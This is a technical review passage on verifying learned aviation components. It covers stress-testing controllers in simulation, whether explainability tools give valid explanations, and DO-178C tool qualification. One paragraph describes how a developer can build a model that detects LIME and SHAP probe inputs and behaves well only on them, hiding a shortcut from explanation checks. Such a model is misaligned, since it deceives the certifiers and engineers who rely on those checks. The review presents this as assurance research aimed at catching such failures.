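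TaxiNet failed so often that the team did not need a targeted search to find failures. It met the requirement in only 55.2% of about 4,000 randomly chosen runs and left the runway in 9.1%. It did badly in early morning light and where another runway crossed its own. Performance also varied on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow moved across the image. This variation disappeared when the team switched off shadows in the simulator. When they replaced the network's position estimates with the true ones, the failing runs all succeeded, so the fault was in the network, not the steering code.

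Retraining on more varied images raised the success rate to 82%. A version trained with extra emphasis on the intersection and the start of the runway reached 86% and left the runway in 0.5% of runs, but it did worse than the other retrained versions along the rest of the runway. When the team continued training the 82% version with added intersection images, its success rate fell to 73%. The side-by-side method from the ACAS X tests would work well for repeating the search after retraining, with the old network as the baseline.

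The overall success rate can also rise while one type of failure becomes more common. In *Towards Robust Autonomous Landing Systems* (2025), three successive versions of a drone landing system succeeded in 25%, 42% and 84% of simulated landings. Collisions fell from 71% to 3%, but poor landings rose from 4% to 13%.

### How far to trust the simulator

A simulator can produce failures that could not happen in flight and miss ones that could. Engineers may spot the unrealistic failures when they investigate them, but they won't investigate failures that never appeared in simulation.

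Both problems affect the ACAS X tests. The simulator left out the traffic alerts that warn pilots before an advisory, so it made some sudden manoeuvres look more likely than they are. It also did not model sensor noise, so the search could not find failures that noise causes. One near-collision began from positions that the aircraft might never reach in real traffic.

The probabilities also need evidence. For two-aircraft encounters, they came from a statistical model fitted to nine months of radar tracks over the United States. Julian and colleagues simply assumed that small pixel changes are more likely than large ones. Their search may still reveal a weakness, but its ranking of failures by likelihood means little.

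Katz and colleagues report that the team for the ACAS Xa collision-avoidance system flew 279 scripted encounters and used the data to correct and validate the simulation tools. A camera-based component needs a further check that simulated images affect the network as real ones would. Julian and colleagues left a comparison with a real aircraft to future work.

Researchers have compared simulation with real flight on a small scale. *FalconWing* (2025) reports ten straight-line landing attempts by a learned controller on a small indoor aircraft, each then replayed in the simulator. All ten succeeded in the simulator, with an average sideways error of 0.37 metres. These were ordinary landings, and nobody has checked whether the simulator matches real flight in the extraordinary ones that a search deliberately looks for. For the runway detector, the engineer should recreate at least some of the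 worst simulated approaches in flight, at a safe height or with a pilot ready to take over.

### Failures that no requirement covers

A search needs a definition of failure, so it cannot target a hazard that nobody has described, but it can reveal unforeseen conditions that cause a defined failure. TaxiNet's requirement, for example, covered distance from the centreline and did not mention shadows or intersections. Once a search has found such a condition, the developer can improve the component, add a requirement, or exclude the condition from the operational design domain, although excluding every runway intersection would leave a taxiing system with little practical use.

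People who study the failing runs may also notice problems that the search's definition of failure doesn't cover. In one TCAS failure, the system gave advisories, cleared them, and then gave new ones, which can confuse pilots. The search targeted only near-collisions, and an automatic pass-or-fail report would have omitted this sequence. Someone who understands the operation should therefore review the simulated flights.

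### When the search finds nothing

The search found no near-collision from 82 of the 100 two-aircraft starting conditions. Lee and colleagues note that either no near-collision was reachable in these cases or the algorithm missed it. They found more failures when they allowed more computing time, so some of the shorter searches had found none where failures existed.

A search that finds no failures also gives no bound on the failure rate. The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are a random sample of expected operations, which a steered search does not provide. Engineers can instead estimate the rate with importance sampling, which makes dangerous encounters more frequent in the simulation and corrects for this when computing the probability. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) examines when a limited number of simulated landings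 is enough to approve a controller, but uses a simplified two-dimensional landing model.

A search that finds one kind of failure may miss others. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) notes that adaptive stress testing tends to settle on a single most likely failure, and proposes a generative model that samples several kinds. The report of a simulation search should give the simulator version and the starting points, in addition to what any adversarial test report needs.

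### Fit with existing simulation practice

Closed-loop search fits aviation practice better than the pixel-level toolkits. Developers of collision-avoidance systems already simulate millions of encounters, and standards committees discuss the results. Adaptive stress testing can use the same simulators and definition of a near-collision. It can also test the compiled program, which a gradient attack usually cannot do.

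The advantage is smaller for camera-based components. A runway detector needs realistic images of many airfields in many kinds of weather, and developers of conventional flight simulators never had to show that a neural network would respond to simulated images as it does to real scenes. Closed-loop runs also take longer. Julian and colleagues needed one to six hours for each tree search, even with a tiny network and some precomputed results. Engineers can save some of that time by using suspicious images from pixel attacks as starting points for simulated approaches.

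### Maturity of closed-loop search

Available software includes NASA's AdaStress and the VerifAI toolkit. Fremont and colleagues publicly released their code connecting VerifAI to X-Plane. To reproduce a failure years later, a project has to archive the simulator and its scenery as well as the search tool, because a new release of X-Plane may draw shadows differently.

In the ACAS X work, two of the search's results could be checked against known answers. The search rediscovered a three-aircraft coordination problem that the developers knew about, and it found more failures for TCAS than for ACAS Xa, which is consistent with the random simulations. No comparable check exists for the learned taxiing controllers, although the shadow experiment convincingly confirmed one cause of failure.

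Adaptive stress testing has a better record on realism than the other search and proof tools reviewed so far, because Lee and colleagues used it on prototypes of a system that later became an international standard. But that system uses tables, while the learned controllers were research prototypes, and even the improved TaxiNet failed 14% of its runs.

Stress testing has not been shown to earn certification credit. Lee and colleagues say that understanding the remaining collision risk was important for certifying ACAS X, and stress testing contributed to that understanding. But the approval also drew on random simulation, flight tests and a published standard, and neither Lee's team nor Katz's reports that an authority credited stress testing with meeting a particular objective. *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, by the NASA researcher Brat, matches AdaStress to one of the means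 of compliance in EASA's first draft guidance on machine learning, but this is Brat's proposal and not a decision by EASA.

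## Producing explanations and checking them

The TaxiNet team traced one weakness to shadows by switching them off in the simulator, but someone had to suspect shadows first. An explainability tool can suggest possible causes, but its output can be wrong, so engineers have to test the explanation as well as the network.

### Who needs the explanation

Suppose the runway detector places a corner four pixels from its true position. Different people will want to know different things about the error:

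- The developer wants to know which part of the image caused it, has full access to the weights and can spend hours on a single case.
- The certifier wants to know whether the network relies on the runway throughout the operational design domain, and why anyone should believe the explanation.
- The pilot has seconds to decide whether to follow the guidance. A confidence indication is more useful than a heatmap.
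- The accident investigator has to explain one output months later, and needs the exact version of the network and the image it received.

Investigators' needs affect the design of the aircraft, because no tool can reconstruct what the network responded to unless the aircraft records the crops the network received. The 520 or so crops from one approach are easy to store, taking up about 26 megabytes at one byte per value. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti and Gigante, 2026) describes EASA as treating after-the-fact explanation for investigators as a third type, alongside explanations for developers and for users.

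### Heatmaps

The simplest saliency maps, or heatmaps, use the gradient, as many attacks do. The gradient shows how the output would change if a pixel changed slightly, which may not be what the engineer wants to know. For example, if a component outputs 2x, capped at 1, the slope at x = 1 is zero. A gradient map therefore marks x as irrelevant, although setting x to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

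Integrated gradients avoids this problem by adding up slopes along a straight path from a baseline, an input chosen to represent missing information. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the formula as

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x̄ + α(x − x̄) ) dα

where x is the image, x̄ is the baseline and α runs from 0 to 1 along the path. In the capped example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so x receives the full credit of 1.

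Two other gradient methods are common for images. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, where the network has condensed the image into a coarse grid, so it marks regions instead of single pixels. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, which produces crisp, attractive pictures.

Occlusion, the method behind Daedalean's heatmaps, covers or blurs one part of the image at a time. With blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, a crop has 64 blocks and a map takes about a third of a second. Occlusion uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients, so engineers can also run it on the implemented model.

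### Shapley values and the choice of baseline

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In an explanation, the inputs are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the actual output and the output at the baseline. The tool starts at the baseline, switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each switch. An input's Shapley value is the average change in output when that input is switched, taken over all possible orders.

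Suppose a component calculates f = a·b, where a and b measure how clearly the left and right edges of a runway are visible. Both are 1, so the output is 1.

| Baseline (a, b) | Order of switching | Change credited to a | Change credited to b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | a, then b | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | b, then a | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | a, then b | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | b, then a | 0 | 1 |
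| (1, 0) | Average | 0 | 1 |

Integrated gradients gives the same two answers. The plain gradient at (1, 1) gives each input 1, as does occlusion that sets one input at a time to zero. All these calculations are correct. The baseline (0, 0) compares the image with one in which neither edge is visible. The baseline (1, 0) compares it with one in which the left edge is already visible, so a gets no credit even though the output would be zero without that edge.

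The engineer therefore has to justify the baseline. A black image is a common choice, but with integrated gradients, any pixel that is already black has xᵢ − x̄ᵢ = 0 and gets no credit. Dark tarmac would look unimportant however much the network relied on it. For the runway detector, a better baseline might be the same scene with the runway painted out, provided the result looks realistic. The engineer should record the reason for the choice before seeing any maps, then repeat the analysis with a second baseline. If the conclusion changes, it reflects the baseline more than the network.

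Exact Shapley values also take too much computation for images, because even 64 blocks can be switched on or off in about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations. SHAP, the best-known tool, approximates the values, for example by sampling orders of the blocks at random. Sampling 1,000 orders would take about 64,000 runs of the network, or a little over five minutes per crop. LIME, another popular tool, runs the network on many altered copies of the image and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. Random sampling can change the explanation from one run to the next unless the team fixes the random seed.

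### Concepts instead of pixels

A heatmap shows where the network is sensitive but not what it responds to there. A bright area over the runway threshold could mean that the network uses the painted stripes, their contrast with the tarmac or the outline of the whole block. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) gives this ambiguity as the reason for concept-based methods, which describe outputs in terms such as "striped" or "square".

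To test for stripes, an engineer collects images with and without them and records the values inside one layer of the network. A simple classifier then finds the direction d in those values that best separates the two groups. The influence of the concept is

∇f · d

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the layer's values. Suppose the layer has only two values, d is (0.6, 0.8), and the slopes of a corner's position are 5 and 0 pixels per unit. Making the image slightly more "striped" then moves the corner at a rate of 3 pixels per unit.

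This method can only test concepts that someone has thought of. The examples of a concept may also have something else in common. If all the photographs with stripes come from large airports, the direction may represent large airports rather than stripes. Other methods find directions automatically, but someone then has to work out what each one means.

### Explanations with a guarantee

A formal explanation is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the output, whatever permitted values the other inputs take. It is minimal if removing any input from the set would break this guarantee.

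Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, compute such explanations with the verifier Marabou. Their tool considers the pixels one by one:

1. It lets the next pixel vary within the permitted range, together with all the pixels it has already freed, and holds the rest fixed.
2. If Marabou proves that the output stays acceptable, the pixel remains free.
3. Otherwise the pixel joins the explanation, and the tool keeps Marabou's counterexample as an illustration of how the output could change.

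The permitted range has an effect similar to that of a baseline, though there is no baseline to choose here. Suppose a and b are again both 1, and the component with f = a·b reports a runway when f is at least 0.5.

| Permitted change to each input | Lowest f if both vary | Lowest f if only one varies | Minimal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.8 | Empty, because no input has to stay fixed |
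| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.6 | Either a or b |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.4 | Both a and b |

In the middle row, the explanation depends on the order of testing. If the tool tries a first, it frees a and keeps b, but if it tries b first, it frees b and keeps a. An engineer who concludes from one such explanation that "the network relied on the right edge" would be reading too much into it.

Formal explanations take a lot of computing. VeriX took nearly three minutes on average to explain an image of a handwritten digit, and its explanations kept 181 of the 784 pixels on average. Explaining a traffic sign took 14 minutes. The runway crop has 16,384 pixels, so one explanation would take 57 days if the check on each pixel ran to the team's five-minute limit.

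Wu and colleagues also explained a small network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the taxiway centreline from images of 27 by 54 pixels. The explanations included the centreline and a more distant line, as expected, but some also included a patch of bare taxiway. The researchers suggest that the network has to check where the line is absent as well as where it is present. That is plausible, and someone looking at a heatmap might have dismissed the patch as noise. They also suggest that small brightness changes caused by weather would not compromise taxiing. This does not follow from the guarantee, because it applies only if the pixels in the explanation stay fixed, and a change in the weather would alter them too.

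*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Airbus and its research partners, makes the method faster. It uses linear bounds to calculate how much each pixel could contribute to a wrong answer, and frees a whole batch of pixels when their combined contribution is too small to matter. The pixels have to be considered together because two inputs can be harmless separately but harmful in combination, like a and b in the middle row above. For one traffic-sign network, the average time fell from 185 seconds with an improved version of VeriX to 7 seconds, and the explanation shrank from 338 pixels to 322. For another, the explanation grew from 313 pixels to 333, so the claim that FAME consistently gives smaller explanations is too strong. The reported tests use digits, traffic signs and a standard set of everyday images, not aircraft data.

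### Randomising the weights

EASA wants explanations to be valid but proposes no way to show it. Researchers have developed several tests that could help.

The easiest way to check an explanation is to replace the network's trained weights with random ones and generate the explanation again. If the heatmap still highlights the runway, it does not depend on what the network learned.

Adebayo and colleagues tested several methods by randomising a network's layers one after another, from the output back to the input. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Those from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, barely changed even when no trained weights were left. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the team had randomised many layers, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original.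 People who judged these maps by eye could easily mistake them for real explanations.

In a second test, the team trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

Some of the failing maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that uses no neural network or training. A runway's outline is often among the sharpest edges in the picture, so a method that merely traces edges would highlight the runway on nearly every image and falsely reassure people checking the runway detector.

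*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that some methods that fail these randomisation tests score very well on other quality measures, so good scores on those measures do not replace the tests. The tests can also be used on other kinds of network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both to object detectors. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises the weights of a vision transformer designed to be interpretable, and the model's maps changed considerably as a result.

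However, the result can depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that guided backpropagation passed modified tests on specially designed tasks. A team should therefore run the test on its own network and images instead of relying on a published list of good and bad methods. Passing is also weak evidence that a map is correct, because a map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong pixels.

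### Deleting what the explanation marks

If an explanation is right, removing the pixels it marks should affect the output more than removing the same number of pixels at random. For the runway detector, an engineer could remove the top 5% of pixels in each map and compare the corner errors.

The engineer has to choose replacement values, which brings back the baseline problem. In the a·b example, an explanation using the baseline (1, 0) gives no credit to a. Replacing a with its baseline value of 1 changes nothing and seems to confirm the explanation, but replacing it with 0 removes the whole output and contradicts it. Crude replacements also create images unlike anything in the training data. A black rectangle on a runway may change the network's output because it is black and rectangular, regardless of what it covers.

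The reverse test keeps the marked pixels and changes everything else. Wu and colleagues applied it to Anchors, a tool that looks for parts of an image that are almost sufficient for the classification. They blended the rest of each image with other images from the same dataset. Over 1,000 such changes per image, only 37 of 100 explanations for digits and 15 of 100 for traffic signs held every time. In one case, the classifier labelled a "keep right" sign with a new background as a "yield" sign with 99.92% confidence.

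VeriX scores 100% in the same table, but the comparison is uneven. VeriX's guarantee covers changes of at most 5% per pixel for digits and 0.5% for traffic signs, while the test of Anchors replaced much of the picture. The result still shows that a plausible set of pixels may not be a complete reason.

### Planting a false cue

The most convincing test of an explanation uses a case with a known answer. The engineer trains a copy of the runway network on images that have a small square added at the edge, and the square's brightness depends on where the runway is. The copy can then learn to use the square's brightness instead of finding the runway.

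Changing the square on new images shows whether the copy uses it. If the predicted corners move, a sound explanation tool must mark the square. It should also assign the square little importance in a network trained without the link. A tool that misses a planted cue like this can't be trusted to find an accidental one, such as distinctive grass in simulator images.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* describes a related experiment with several objects in each image. One network learned to identify the digit and another the shape, and the heatmaps correctly highlighted whichever object determined the label. This is encouraging, but separate objects are easy to highlight, whereas haze or a colour tint covers the whole image and leaves no particular region for a heatmap to mark.

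### Manipulated and accidental errors

Adebayo and colleagues cite two earlier teams that manipulated saliency maps. Fresz and colleagues cite further work showing that a developer can produce almost any explanation, even with established methods. One trick exploits the fact that LIME and SHAP run the network on altered inputs, which often look unlike real data. A dishonest developer can build a model that detects altered inputs and behaves well only on those. The resulting explanation reflects the good behaviour, while the model uses a forbidden shortcut on real images.

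Misleading explanations can also arise by accident. Suppose a network's output is 2x and a pixel has the value 0.5. One common quick explanation method multiplies the input by the slope, which gives the pixel a credit of 1. If an engineer then shifts the brightness scale so that the same pixel has the value 0, and adds 1 to the network's output to compensate, the output for every image stays the same but the pixel's credit drops to 0. Image-processing code often rescales brightness, so the team should keep that code under the same configuration control as the weights.

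### The Stanford landing study

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, May 2026) is the most detailed attempt to use explanations as evidence for an aviation component. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the calculations inside a network represent. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues examined the internal values of a network that locates runway corners.

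Their network is a vision transformer, which divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. A final stage with only about 1,500 weights turns these descriptions into corner positions. The team kept this stage small so that the network had to do most of its processing in the patch descriptions, where they could study it.

The images came from LARDv2, a public dataset of runway approaches described in *LARD 2.0* (2026). The median error on the test images was 1.9 pixels and the mean was 4.4. Valentin and colleagues warn that errors above two pixels can shift the estimated aircraft position by hundreds of metres. The network is accurate enough to study but far from keeping the error on every corner within two pixels.

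The team then searched for a dictionary of 512 recurring directions, called atoms, and approximated each patch description z as

z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x₅₁₂d₅₁₂, with at most eight of the x values different from zero

where each d is an atom and each x is its strength in that patch. The approximation captured over 90% of the variation in a sample of the descriptions.

To identify the atoms related to runways, the team compared how often each atom is active in LARDv2's four sources: the X-Plane simulator, Google Earth Studio, ArcGIS and Bing Maps. An atom that is active about equally often in all four probably represents something they share, such as runway edges, and the team calls it content. An atom that is active mostly in one source probably represents that source's appearance and is called style. Each atom's score is the standard deviation of its four activity rates divided by their mean.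 Rates of 10%, 11%, 9% and 10% give a score of 0.07, while rates of 30%, 2%, 4% and 4% give 1.16. The team classes the lower-scoring half of the atoms as content.

By the team's measure, 82% of the final stage's reliance fell on content atoms. The abstract describes this as almost all of the weight, which is generous when 18% fell on style. There are also reasons to doubt what the 82% means:

- Splitting the atoms at the median makes half of them content for any network, good or bad.
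- A second network, trained from scratch, had a much larger median error of 3.2 pixels but scored 80%. The researchers acknowledge that the score cannot explain the difference in performance.
- Atoms that are active more often score higher on reliance, and they may also be more likely to count as content, because the content measure divides by the average activity rate. Repeating the calculation with random weights in the final stage would show how much of the 82% comes from this overlap. The study doesn't report such a test.

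The team also built a monitor that could run in flight. It checks which atoms are active in a summary of the image and accepts the network's output only if enough relevant atoms are present. Training selected an average of 34 of the 512 atoms, and 78% of those selected were content atoms. The monitor's AUROC was 0.96, meaning it scored a suitable image above an unsuitable one 96% of the time.

That figure comes from an artificial dataset. The suitable images were crops that contained the runway, and the unsuitable ones were crops of the same pictures with all four runway corners outside the frame. The monitor therefore learned to recognise whether a runway was in view, which is much easier than recognising when the corner positions are wrong. The team didn't test it on snow, glare or a river with two bridges. They used the same test images to fit the dictionary and to build and test the monitor,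 so the result lacks a fully independent check. They also didn't compare the monitor with simpler ones, such as disagreement between several networks.

Valentin and colleagues also note that if all four image sources have clear skies, an atom that responds to clear skies will count as content. They acknowledge that they did not switch atoms off to see whether the corner positions changed as predicted, and that they studied only one task and one type of network. They say certification would also require a specification of which atoms should be content, an analysis of how completely the dictionary covers the network's internal values, and evidence that the atoms remain stable after retraining.

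Many airports in the data have parallel runways, so the researchers painted a small coloured block in the corner of the image to indicate which runway the network should find. They excluded that patch from the analysis, but if the network uses the block, the information must reach the patches that show the runways. The team could therefore have tested the method against a cue with a known effect by changing the block from red to blue and checking which atoms responded.

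### Can explanations count as evidence?

Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts in Germany, Austria and Switzerland between January and March 2024. All had worked on explainability or certification, though not specifically in aviation. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts. The interviews are therefore better evidence of which arguments experts make than of how common each view is.

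One group expected explanations to play a minor part in certification. They thought the methods were not robust or complete enough for complex systems, and preferred limits on measured performance. Almost all interviewees doubted that explainability could be measured, at least without user studies. Two pointed out that certifiers check whether evidence meets the standard's requirements but usually assume the evidence itself is correct. A heatmap may be incorrect even if everyone is honest.

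The other group, which included many who had used explanations successfully, argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects and that explanations reveal them. They wanted explanations to be one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle safety standard, offers a precedent. It recommends analysing whether a model's decisions rest on relevant data, and Fresz and colleagues note that this analysis can form part of the pass criteria.

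*Explainable AI* (2026) makes a more ambitious proposal, arguing that explanations could help make formal certification possible. It suggests checking whether explanations remain stable in unusual conditions, and treating inconsistent ones as a sign that the model is uncertain. This would produce a record that regulators could inspect. However, stability is weak evidence that an explanation is correct. Guided backpropagation, for example, produces nearly the same explanation even after the network's weights are randomised.

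In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) applied certification guidance to ADIMA, a real avionics function that identifies which light is connected to an aircraft computer by measuring voltage at several currents. One version controls cabin lighting at level D and another emergency lighting at level A. They judged all of EASA's explainability objectives inapplicable because the system does not interact with the crew. That reasoning covers explanations for pilots but not those for engineers and certifiers.

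The team's work suggests that developers of such a system do need explanations. The team also built a safety argument using the Overarching Properties, an approach developed with NASA and the FAA under which applicants must show that a system does what it should and nothing harmful besides. Part of that argument is the use of explainability methods to look for unintended behaviour. ADIMA's classifier gave a wrong answer for every motor and every empty connection in the tests, usually with 100% confidence. A second network, which checks whether a measurement resembles the training data, caught these cases but missed a new type of green light that behaved electrically like a blue one. For a component this small, the measured curves are enough to explain the mistake, and a heatmap would add little.

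Luettig and colleagues consider methods such as LIME, SHAP and saliency maps mainly useful for debugging. They see more potential for certification in methods that describe a whole model, but warn that these can miss how the model behaves in extreme cases.

The case for using explanations in debugging is strong because an engineer can check what they suggest without trusting the tool. For example, an engineer could follow up Daedalean's Buochs heatmaps by replacing the runway's surroundings in those images and measuring the corner errors. Larger errors would be evidence of a problem even if the heatmap was poorly made.

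Explanations are hard to use as evidence that a network is sound. Heatmaps cover only the images examined, even if the method passes the randomisation, deletion and planted-cue tests. A formal explanation supports a stronger claim, but only for one image and a stated range of changes to it. For now, explanations are most useful in a certification case as the recorded reason for choosing particular tests, with the test results as the evidence.

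### Maturity of the explainability tools

Several open-source toolkits offer the methods described here. Besides SHAP, the following are worth considering for the runway detector:

| Toolkit | Main function | Fit with the runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| Captum | Gradient, occlusion, Shapley and concept methods for PyTorch | Broad choice, and works with numerical outputs such as corner positions |
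| Xplique | Heatmaps, concept methods and quality measures, from the French DEEL research programme | Useful for comparing methods |
| XAITK | Heatmaps that need only a model's outputs | Suits the first network, which draws boxes around runways |
| Quantus | Tests of explanations, including weight randomisation | Checks heatmaps made with other tools |
| VeriX | Minimal explanations with a guarantee | Research code, too slow for the full crop |

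The widely used toolkits are well maintained and have numbered releases, but popularity is a poor guide to quality. Fresz and colleagues found that practitioners often chose SHAP because it was free and easy to use, although they knew of the criticisms of it. VeriX and FAME are closer to research code. They also depend on verifiers, whose mistakes would carry over into the explanations.

A team can check explainability tools against known answers by planting cues or randomising the model's weights, and several methods have failed such checks. Most published checks cover classifiers, so the team would again have to build its own test cases for the runway detector.

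Some of the tools have been used on realistic aviation tasks. Daedalean made heatmaps for a system it flew, and the Stanford team studied a landing network of realistic size. But the Stanford images came from simulators and satellite pictures, not a camera on an aircraft, and VeriX's taxiing images had only 1,458 pixels.

No study described here reports that an authority gave certification credit for an explanation. Before citing heatmaps as proof that the network has no unintended behaviour, a developer would have to agree with the authority on what a correct explanation is and how to test for one.

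## Deciding whether a tool must be qualified

A developer has to qualify a tool when relying on its output without checking it. A search program may not need qualification when an engineer uses it to find bugs, but may need it once a certification report cites the fact that it found no bugs.

### The rule and how to apply it

Under section 12.2 of DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates an activity that the standard requires, such as code review, and nobody verifies its output. An engineer can apply the rule in four steps:

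1. Name the required activity that the tool eliminates, reduces or automates. If there is none, the tool needs no qualification.
2. Ask whether a person or a separate tool verifies the output. If so, the tool again needs no qualification.
3. Otherwise, work out what a fault in the tool could do to the airborne software. This determines which criterion applies.
4. Look up the qualification level for that criterion and the software's assurance level.

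The second step needs the most care because a tool can report a false failure or miss a real one. Replaying the reported failures catches only the first kind of error.

Compilers are an example of why the second step matters. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) lists them among the tools that can introduce errors into airborne software. Developers seldom qualify them, however, because the required tests run on the compiled machine code and so check the compiler's output.

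### Three criteria and five levels

DO-178C has three criteria:

- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so a fault in the tool could insert an error.
- **Criterion 2:** the tool could fail to detect an error, and the developer also uses its output to justify dropping or reducing some other activity.
- **Criterion 3:** the tool could fail to detect an error, but the developer claims credit only for the activity that the tool automates.

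The criterion and the assurance level together give a tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5:

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The FAA gives the same levels in its guidance on tools qualified under the previous version of the standard. EASA aligns its guidance with the FAA's as far as practicable, so an applicant can normally plan one classification for both authorities.

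Conventional software offers a simple illustration of the difference between criteria 2 and 3. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, gives the example of a program that checks source code against a coding standard. Criterion 3 applies if the developer claims credit only for that check. If a static analyser shows that the code can never divide by zero, and the developer also drops the tests for that error, criterion 2 applies because the analyser's result replaces tests that could have caught the error too. Pothon explains that DO-178C relies on several successive checks, and a tool that replaces one of them needs closer scrutiny at levels A and B.

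At level C, criteria 2 and 3 both lead to TQL-5. The developer still has to justify the credit claimed, and the difference between the criteria matters if a landing aid that only advises the pilot later becomes an automatic landing system at level A.

### Tools for a level C runway detector

No authority has published a ruling on the tools below, so the table applies the criteria as they stand.

| Use of the tool | Check on the output | Criterion | At level C | At level A |
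|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack search to find bugs | Engineer replays every failure | None | No qualification | No qualification |
| Attack search whose clean result supports a robustness claim | None | 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Verifier whose proofs replace robustness tests on the flight computer | None | 2 | TQL-5 | TQL-4 |
| Code generator that turns the network into source code | None | 1 | TQL-3 | TQL-1 |
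| Heatmaps that suggest further tests | The tests themselves | None | No qualification | No qualification |
| Heatmaps offered as evidence of no unintended behaviour | None | 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

An attack tool that only finds bugs can do little harm. An engineer can replay each reported failure without the tool, so a false alarm wastes an hour or so. If the tool misses a failure, the project is no worse off than if nobody had run the search, provided the team still carries out every required activity by other means.

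Once the team cites the absence of failures as evidence, criterion 3 applies because a faulty tool could hide an error. Qualification shows that the tool carried out the intended search, but it can't show that the network has no failures. For example, a qualified version of the one-step gradient method would still miss failures that a search with smaller steps finds. The authority therefore has to accept the search method as well as the tool.

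A proof supports a stronger claim than a search that finds no failures, so developers are tempted to drop other tests. Using a proof to replace those tests at level A requires TQL-4, which few academic tools could reach because their developers never kept the necessary records. Pothon describes a fallback in which the applicant qualifies the tool at TQL-5 and claims credit only for what the tool directly verifies. For the runway detector, the proofs would count towards the robustness property, and the team would still run the tests on the flight computer.

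The code generator has the most demanding entry in the table because its errors can become part of the airborne software. At level C, a developer must either qualify the generator to TQL-3 or verify its output.

System architecture can lower the qualification level a tool needs. *Runway Sign Classifier*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, describes an experimental level C system that reads airport signs with two different neural networks. Conventional code compares the two outputs and suppresses them if they disagree. In their analysis, this allows each network to be level D, so a code generator whose output goes unchecked would need TQL-4 instead of TQL-3. But the design calls for different programming languages, so the team would need two generators. The verification tools are at TQL-5 either way.

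### Training software and small scripts

The criteria predate learned components and don't fit training software well. It calculates the weights, which become part of the airborne software, so criterion 1 seems to apply. It is harder to decide whether the weights count as verified, because the team tests the trained network but may miss the rare inputs that would reveal a training fault.

*Tool Qualification Aspects in ML-Based Airborne Systems Development* (Dmitriev, Kaakai and colleagues, 2023) proposes extending the qualification criteria to tools that manage training data and train models. It also suggests that qualifying machine-learning tools could make up for some of the known gaps in verifying the networks. The proposal has no official standing, but an applicant should settle early with the authority whether such tools need qualification, because the answer could affect attack tools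 as well. If the team adds attack images to the training data, as EASA suggests, the attack tool's output influences the network's weights. A fault that mislabels those images could then introduce an error into the network, as well as cause the tool to miss one.

Small scripts deserve the same attention. In the sign reader, the comparison between the two networks depends on how much their boxes overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. Dmitriev and colleagues fitted a statistical distribution to the overlaps in their test images and set the minimum at 0.32, to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. They report a mean overlap of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.54, but values between 0 and 1 with that mean can't have a standard deviation above 0.47. This may be only a misprint, but the threshold is used in the monitor that the level C argument depends on. The script needs no qualification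 if an engineer checks the threshold without it, by counting how many overlaps in the test images fall below 0.32.

### What qualification requires

According to *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021), a tool's user is responsible for qualifying it, and the qualification holds only for a specific application. A supplier can help by providing a qualification kit, a package of documents that may include the tool's requirements, user instructions, error messages and test reports. A supplier who advertises a "qualified" tool is usually selling such a kit. The buyer still has to show that the tool works for their purpose on their computers.

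DO-330 groups the user's work into seven objectives, which Pothon explains. The user establishes whether the tool needs qualification and at what level, writes tool operational requirements describing what the project needs from the tool, and installs the tool where the project will use it. The other four objectives are checks:

- The operational requirements are sound as requirements.
- The installed tool meets them.
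- They are complete and relevant for the credit claimed.
- The tool, when run, meets the project's actual needs.

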